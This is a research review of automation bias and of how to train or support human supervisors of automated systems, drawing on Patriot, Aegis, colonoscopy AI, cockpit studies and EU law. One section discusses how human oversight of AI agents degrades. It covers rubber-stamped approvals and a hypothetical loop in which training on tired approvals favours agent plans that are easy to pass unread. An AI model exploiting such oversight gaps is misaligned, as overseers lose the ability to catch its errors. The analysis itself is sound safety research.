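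The cadets were also better at the task. In five practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Some of the public's "automation bias" may therefore have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

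The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores. But five pictures measure ability only roughly, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference. In the same analysis, a participant's background in AI did not predict errors. This is consistent with competence in the task mattering more than knowledge of the aid, but the comparison cannot establish it.

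West Point could separate the effects of training from those of selection by giving its AI instruction to a random half of a year's cadets one term early, then testing all of them before the other half begins. The test should also measure omission errors, which this experiment could not do because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

### The Patriot shootings

The US Army had to ask what its Patriot crews need to know after the air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and in automatic mode the system fires unless a human operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the shootings at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre. His *Looking Back at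 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that US units engaged 11 targets in the campaign, nine ballistic missiles and these two aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply, and fired. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show.

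The inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on the threats they would face in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In that sense, the crew made a commission error that their training encouraged.

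But better training might not have saved the Tornado. The inquiry listed doctrine and training as one of eight contributing factors. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the battery lacked the codes for a second kind of identification query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. US Central Command found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

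How long the crew had to think is also uncertain. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. With a minute, a crew that suspected a mistake could have watched the track for a while before firing, but in under ten seconds even an expert could do little more than accept or reject the classification.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. To weigh that danger, the crew needed to know how often Patriot misclassified aircraft as missiles. Operational tests had revealed such errors before the war, but Hawley found that operator training did not cover them. The crew therefore lacked knowledge of the aid that skill in air defence could not replace.

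The second shooting shows this even more clearly. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Patriot then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the reported missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead.

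The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias. Practice with the system's modes might have helped this officer, but years of practice at identifying aircraft would not have helped much.

### How long it takes to train a supervisor

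The Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. Crews had to complete set tasks in a set order, and the Army took success at this as proof that they were ready for combat. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), from the Army Research Laboratory, compares the time it took to qualify for several similar jobs.

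| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller, en route centre | 28 to 40 months |

The Israeli and air traffic control figures include long periods of supervised work. American Patriot officers, by contrast, could qualify after about four months of courses and as little as four months on the job. Maintenance took up more than half of the enlisted assistants' initial course.

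The table makes it plausible that American crews had too little preparation, but it does not show that longer training would have prevented the shootings. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for Israeli crews, who were also defending different airspace. They doubt whether even well-prepared operators could reliably tell when to trust the system, and they call for research on this.

Training operators to be sceptical carries its own risk. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, contrast Patriot with Aegis, a similar system on US Navy ships. The Navy prefers people to make the decisions and warns crews that parts of the system can fail. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting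 Iranian vessels and under extreme stress, misread or disregarded this and reported a military aircraft that was descending.

After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its Patriot courses and taught operators how to question the computer's classification. Similar errors still occurred in a 2006 test of new software. The unit in that test had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so the test was not a fair trial of better training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that such errors continued in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The courses were hardly any longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

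Hawley knows the subject well but is not neutral, since he had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. Yet after 35 years of work on Patriot, he had become less confident in training as the obvious remedy, and was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system.

### Learning a job that the machine already does

An automated system is a poor place to learn. Beginners on a manual system can start with simple cases and work up to hard ones. Automation often takes over the simple cases, so people step in only when something unusual happens. Hawley and colleagues therefore ask whether operators can become experts by training only on the automated system, or must first learn on a less automated one.

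The psychologist Gary Klein argues that technology which filters information can prevent novices from becoming experts. Experts recognise a situation from patterns in the raw data. If the computer shows only its conclusions, newcomers never see the data that would teach them those patterns. Unlike people who have lost a skill, they cannot restore it with a refresher course, because they never had it. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of supervisors.

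Air traffic controllers practise on simulations with roughly two instructors for each student, one to coach and one to check particular skills. They then spend two or three years as apprentices before they direct traffic unsupervised. A controller who moves to another centre starts the on-the-job training again, though an experienced one may finish it sooner. The US aviation authority evidently regards local knowledge as a part of competence that a general qualification may not cover.

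### Losing skill by supervising

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to Sánchez, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

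This is a large fall, and with 1,443 patients it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so other changes over the same months could have contributed. Doctors may also have used AI for some kinds of patient and not others, which would change the mix of patients they examined without it. Sánchez treats the result as a single finding, limited by the study's design, that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

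Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Experienced specialists are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark growths, and kept searching less actively after it was switched off. The distinction matters for training because a doctor might recover the habit of searching within days but could take much longer to relearn a lost skill.

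Using AI could still benefit patients overall. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.8 and 14.4 percentage points. If that share falls by 6 points in examinations without AI, a hospital would still detect adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 40% of examinations with the smaller gain, or 30% with the larger. This assumes that doctors who have lost some skill gain as much from AI as the doctors in the trials did.

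The calculation leaves out the supervisor's job of finding the growths that the AI does not mark. Doctors who search less well without AI probably also miss more of these growths, but the Polish study did not test this. To test it directly, researchers could show doctors recordings of examinations in which the AI failed to mark some adenomas, once before the doctors start using AI and again several months later.

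In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested how well 16 airline pilots could fly by hand in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

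Those are the skills that a supervisor needs most. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, needed to recognise that the GPS had failed, not to steer better. A company worried about fading skills may think first of manual skills, because clumsy steering is easy to see, even though its supervisors' understanding of what the system should be doing has faded more.

### What practice restores

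Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that how airline pilots handled the controls in a simulator was related to how much they had flown by hand very recently. If recent flying explains this relationship, short, frequent practice sessions should help more than one long session a year. But pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do it both more often and better, so the result does not show how much skill an out-of-practice pilot would regain through practice.

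Casner and colleagues' findings suggest that what people practise also matters. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps the map display practises steering and leaves the navigation to the computer. To practise navigating, the pilot has to work out the aircraft's position from the basic instruments and check the answer afterwards. A radiologist could do the equivalent by writing down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result.

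Hospitals could measure the benefit of regular unaided practice by randomly assigning half of their colonoscopy specialists to work without AI one day a week, then comparing both groups on unaided examinations after some months. They would need about 820 of these examinations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a recovery from 22.4% to 28.4%, and more if some doctors are much better than others.

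Such practice would harm some patients. Going by the two randomised trials, for every 100 people examined without AI, doctors would miss adenomas in roughly 9 to 14 in whom they would have found one with it. A hospital could reduce this harm by having the doctor search unaided first, then switch the AI on for a second look before the examination ends. Practising on recorded examinations would put no patients at risk, but it would train doctors only to recognise adenomas on screen, because someone else has already decided where to point the camera.

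## Whether to train the supervisor or change the task

Having hospital specialists work without AI one day a week both trains them and changes their job. Other remedies change only the job, by altering what supervisors are accountable for, which tasks they do by hand, what the aid shows them or when they see its answer. These remedies will appeal to anyone who doubts that a course's effects last through months of routine work, because a schedule or display stays in place after people forget the course. But like training, they need evidence of their effect on both omission and commission errors.

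### Accountability

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people make fewer errors when they expect to have to justify their performance. In a simulated flight task with 181 participants, those who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were accountable for neither.

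Accountability is one of the few remedies that seem to reduce both omission and commission errors, and it requires no teaching. Its effect fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it. Students in a laboratory normally lose nothing by following a wrong instruction, and accountability gives them something to lose.

Mosier and colleagues, however, found that accountability had no significant effect on airline pilots. Pilots already answer to their airline and the regulator, and in a real aircraft they risk their own lives, so an experimenter can add very little to their accountability. If that is the reason, accountability should most help supervisors who have had little at stake, such as online workers paid a fixed fee to review an AI system's output.

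An employer also has to choose carefully what to hold people accountable for. Reviewers who expect blame for every error they accept, but not for rejecting correct outputs, will probably reject too much. Accountability also can't help people who had no way to catch the error.

### Taking over for ten minutes

Bainbridge wanted operators to control the process by hand for part of every shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a brief return to manual control. In three half-hour sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engine task, and they had to detect the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had monitored badly until then took it over.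 A control group left the engine task to the automation throughout.

All the groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more afterward. So a small change in the schedule, which took ten minutes out of ninety, reduced omission errors.

The interruption may have disrupted participants' fixed way of dividing their attention, as changes in reliability seem to have done in the 1993 simulation. But participants also practised recognising engine faults while they did the task themselves, so part of the benefit may have come from training. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving some people ten minutes of an unrelated manual task, which would interrupt their routine without teaching them about the engine.

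Parasuraman and colleagues followed people for only about 40 minutes after they handed the task back to the automation, so an employer can't tell whether operators need a manual spell every hour or every week. They also didn't test wrong diagnoses. Manual control might help there too, by reminding people what normal readings look like, but that is a guess.

Someone or something must also decide when control passes between the person and the computer. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, tested two ways of deciding this. In the first experiment, with 40 students, a computer switched a tracking task between manual and automatic. For half the students, the switches depended on their brain activity. The other half had the same schedule of switches regardless of their own brain activity. The groups did not differ significantly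 on any measure of performance. In the second experiment, half of the participants could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds. They did worse on another of their tasks than people who had the same schedule without the choice, and they reported a higher workload.

These results are not evidence against returning control, because the groups in each experiment did the same amount of manual work. The participants were also monitoring one system while control of a different task switched between them and the automation, whereas in the 1996 study people took over the task they had been monitoring. The results with the button do suggest that a busy operator shouldn't also have to decide when to take over, and a fixed schedule would avoid that.

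### Showing when the aid is unsure

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time still can't tell whether it is right this time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

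The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This matters because most of the training experiments count an error as soon as a person accepts a wrong output, while a pilot in a real cockpit may still have time to undo it.

All these pilots were experienced enough to teach others, so the display gave them something their expertise had not. The AI-trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also did better with cues that varied from one recommendation to the next.

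How much such a display can help depends on how many of the aid's errors are marked as doubtful. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful. If 7 of the wrong ones are among those 20, a supervisor who checks only the doubtful recommendations can catch 7 errors, while checking 20 at random would catch 2 on average. But if the aid is usually confident when it is wrong, and only 1 error is among the doubtful ones, the supervisor can catch only that 1, which is fewer than random checking would catch on average.

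Supervisors also have to notice the display. The letters SOL and DR on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver were a kind of confidence display. For more than 34 hours they correctly indicated that the receiver had lost its satellite signal and was using dead reckoning, but the crew didn't notice them.

A cue attached to a recommendation can't help when the aid recommends nothing. An aid could instead show how well it can currently detect faults, for example when a sensor is dirty. This might reduce omission errors, but McGuirl and Sarter's count of stalls does not separate out the cases where the aid missed the ice altogether.

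### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept an output, usually by having them record their own answer first. People who have already looked for themselves should be harder to anchor, and they can't open the readings just to confirm a diagnosis they haven't seen yet. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such procedures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although users liked them less. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even doctors deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment.

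A trial published in November 2026 had a less welcome result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half of the participants saw the AI system's answer before classifying each recording. The other half classified it themselves first, then saw the answer and could change their minds.

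The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone badly wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, participants who had answered first scored 52%, and those who had seen the AI's answer first scored 65%. Chance could explain this gap, which has a rough 95% confidence interval of −2 to 27 percentage points, so it is only weak evidence that cognitive forcing did harm. Over all 40 recordings, the two groups scored almost the same, and the trial gives no sign that forcing helped.

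The forced answers are more informative. On the last ten recordings, participants' first answers were about as accurate as at the start, but their final answers were less accurate. The AI was always wrong on these recordings and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

This is the strong form of automation bias. Of the 11 students who made the error in the second Berlin experiment, only one clearly showed it. The results may differ because the Berlin students had readings that plainly contradicted the aid, while a listener who hears a faint murmur has only an impression. The listeners' confidence in their first answers fell over the session even though their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves instead of the system.

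Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly. They got no feedback on which answers had been right, which may be why they learned so little from the 20 wrong outputs.

The trial is a severe test, since few hospitals will encounter a system whose accuracy falls from 90% to zero within 40 cases. Recording an answer first might still help with a system that is wrong once in 20 cases. It might also preserve skill, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, because the doctor keeps making diagnoses. A hospital could reasonably adopt the procedure to keep doctors in practice, while expecting it to prevent few errors.

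The study provides little evidence about omission errors. Of the system's 20 mistakes, 12 were false alarms and 8 were cases where it classified an abnormal sound as normal, and the published accuracy figures combine the two. Even in those 8 cases, the system gave participants an explicit answer they could question, which they would not get from an alarm that failed to sound.

### Which errors each remedy addresses

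| Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the errors in a briefing | No significant effect | About a third fewer among students, no significant effect among pilots |
| Practising with a failing aid | 18% instead of 80% after practice with missed alarms | 5% instead of 20% after one wrong diagnosis |
| Accountability | Fewer in the student experiment | Fewer in the student experiment, no significant effect among pilots |
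| Ten minutes of manual control | Fewer | Not tested |
| Updated confidence information | Not tested separately | Fewer stalls |
| Answering before the AI | Not tested separately | No improvement in the heart-sound trial |

Studies have mostly tested changes to what supervisors see in cases where the aid gives a wrong output, partly because these are easier to stage than cases where it misses something. It is also hard to imagine a display that draws attention to something the aid has not detected. Returning control to the person for a while avoids this problem because they then have to look at everything.

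Few experiments have compared training with redesign on the same task. Skitka came closest with the student crews, where the briefing about errors reduced commission errors and the "Verify" prompt did not. But a prompt that is the same every time is about the weakest redesign possible. Neither this result nor the stalls in McGuirl and Sarter's simulator shows whether a good course works better than a good confidence display, because the two studies measured different things in different people.

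### Agents and their overseers

All these experiments lasted hours or days. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss what happens to people who supervise AI agents for much longer, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running programs, and asks its user to approve some of them.

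The argument starts from Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they no longer use. People who hand work to an agent get less practice at judging that work, so they become less able to supervise the agent as they come to depend on it. Agents make this worse by producing plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users who see repeated approval requests stop paying close attention. Some developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

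Mitchell and colleagues then raise the possibility of a feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider, though they don't show that it has happened. Companies may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired overseers approve plans that read smoothly, training would favour such plans, which are even easier to approve without reading.

Part of the loop could work like this. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. If retraining the agent removes exactly the errors they caught, 10 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain, and the same reviewers now catch 16 of those 50, or 32%. Their catch rate has fallen although they are as skilled and attentive as before. An employer who saw only the two overall rates might send them for training they did not need.

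The evidence that overseers themselves get worse is thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports by developers who find the work stultifying, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. The developers' reports don't show that they miss more errors, and the essay writers were using a model, not supervising one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes most earlier work as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI in real jobs.

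Some training effects are large, as with the Berlin students who practised with missed alarms, but they do not rule out the decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Those students took their test within hours, while Mitchell and colleagues are writing about extended use. Training could raise the level from which supervisors start and still leave them declining from there.

Mitchell and colleagues do not reject training either. Their remedies include regular work without AI, courses on the kinds of error to expect, and practice in noticing one's own fatigue. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, fewer and better-chosen requests for approval, planted errors, and separating the person who approves an output from anyone who gains by its approval. They argue that many of these measures keep working when the overseer's judgment has faded, which is the best argument for changing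 the task. Someone too tired to review a plan properly may also be too tired to remember a course about fatigue, but their shift will still end on schedule.

Most of their list still needs testing with agents. For example, they recommend that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, which they say prevents anchoring. The heart-sound trial, which came out three months later, gives reason to doubt this. There is better support for their proposal to watch whether review time fails to rise as an agent's work gets more complex. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, only the students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down at the contradictory readings. An employer who used this measure would have to keep it out of performance evaluations, since reviewers who know they are being timed can simply wait before they click.

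### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on both design and training. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support.

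Article 4 also covers AI systems that are not high-risk. As adopted, it required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July, delays the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for the products covered by Annex I. It followed a European Parliament resolution of 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives 27 July as the day the regulation came into force.

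| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies |
| Oversight of listed uses, such as hiring (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the literacy duty with a call on governments to encourage literacy. The duty appears to have survived in some form. The guide reports that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* still classifies the duty as a requirement on organisations. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, says the main changes concern deadlines and the powers of supervisory authorities.

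The literacy duty, the only one of the three in force, has the weakest support from the experiments. The text about ChatGPT's limits did not measurably help high school students, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* can't show whether 20 hours of training helped the doctors. General knowledge of AI may be worth having for other reasons, but an employer who has taught it to staff should not assume that they will now catch errors.

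Skitka's briefing about errors gave the student crews something close to awareness of automation bias, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Article 14 also describes automation bias as relying too much on a system's output, which applies more to commission errors. Missing a fault because there was no output fits better under the separate requirement to detect malfunctions. That requirement goes with understanding the system's limits, and knowing where an aid fails is one of the more promising defences against omission errors.

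Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Pairs of students in Skitka's experiments made as many errors as individuals, but they worked on the same task with the same aid. Separate verification is therefore important, because a second person who can see that the first has already approved the match may add very little.

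The duty in Article 26 to assign competent people is the one the evidence best supports, since competence in the work does seem to help. But the article doesn't specify what competence means or how to demonstrate it. One hospital might test its radiologists without AI, have them practise on cases where the software fails, and then count how many of its errors they miss. Another might show them a slide presentation. Both could say they had trained their staff, but only the first would know whether the training had worked. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured procedures for overriding a system, and training that teaches clinicians not to accept or dismiss its outputs without thinking.

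The article's list doesn't include time, although a broad reading of "support" could cover it. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that lists time as one of four conditions for useful oversight, along with knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. If supervisors skip checks because other tasks compete for their attention, even a competent radiologist will skip them when given 30 seconds for each scan.

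### What American airlines must train

US aviation law treats monitoring as a separate duty. The Federal Aviation Administration amended its training rules for airlines in 2013, in *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply with the main changes. A pilot who is at the controls but not flying must carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual, and airlines must train pilots to monitor effectively. Pilots must also practise flying by hand in a simulator, including with unreliable airspeed readings.

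A written list of duties changes the task as well as the training. If a manual requires a pilot to call out the altitude at fixed points in a descent, the pilot has a set time to check it, which a supervisor waiting for a silent failure normally lacks. The callout can also become routine, as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty did.

The airspeed exercise is a form of failure exposure, and it addresses the trouble Casner and colleagues' pilots had recognising a failed instrument. The Berlin experiments suggest it will prepare pilots much better for a false airspeed reading than for a warning system that fails to give a warning.

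Training rules also leave the cockpit's design unchanged. In their report on Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues also compare the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. They conclude that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and that each philosophy has its own risks. A pilot who switches between Airbus and Boeing aircraft may therefore need to learn new ways in which the automation can mislead.
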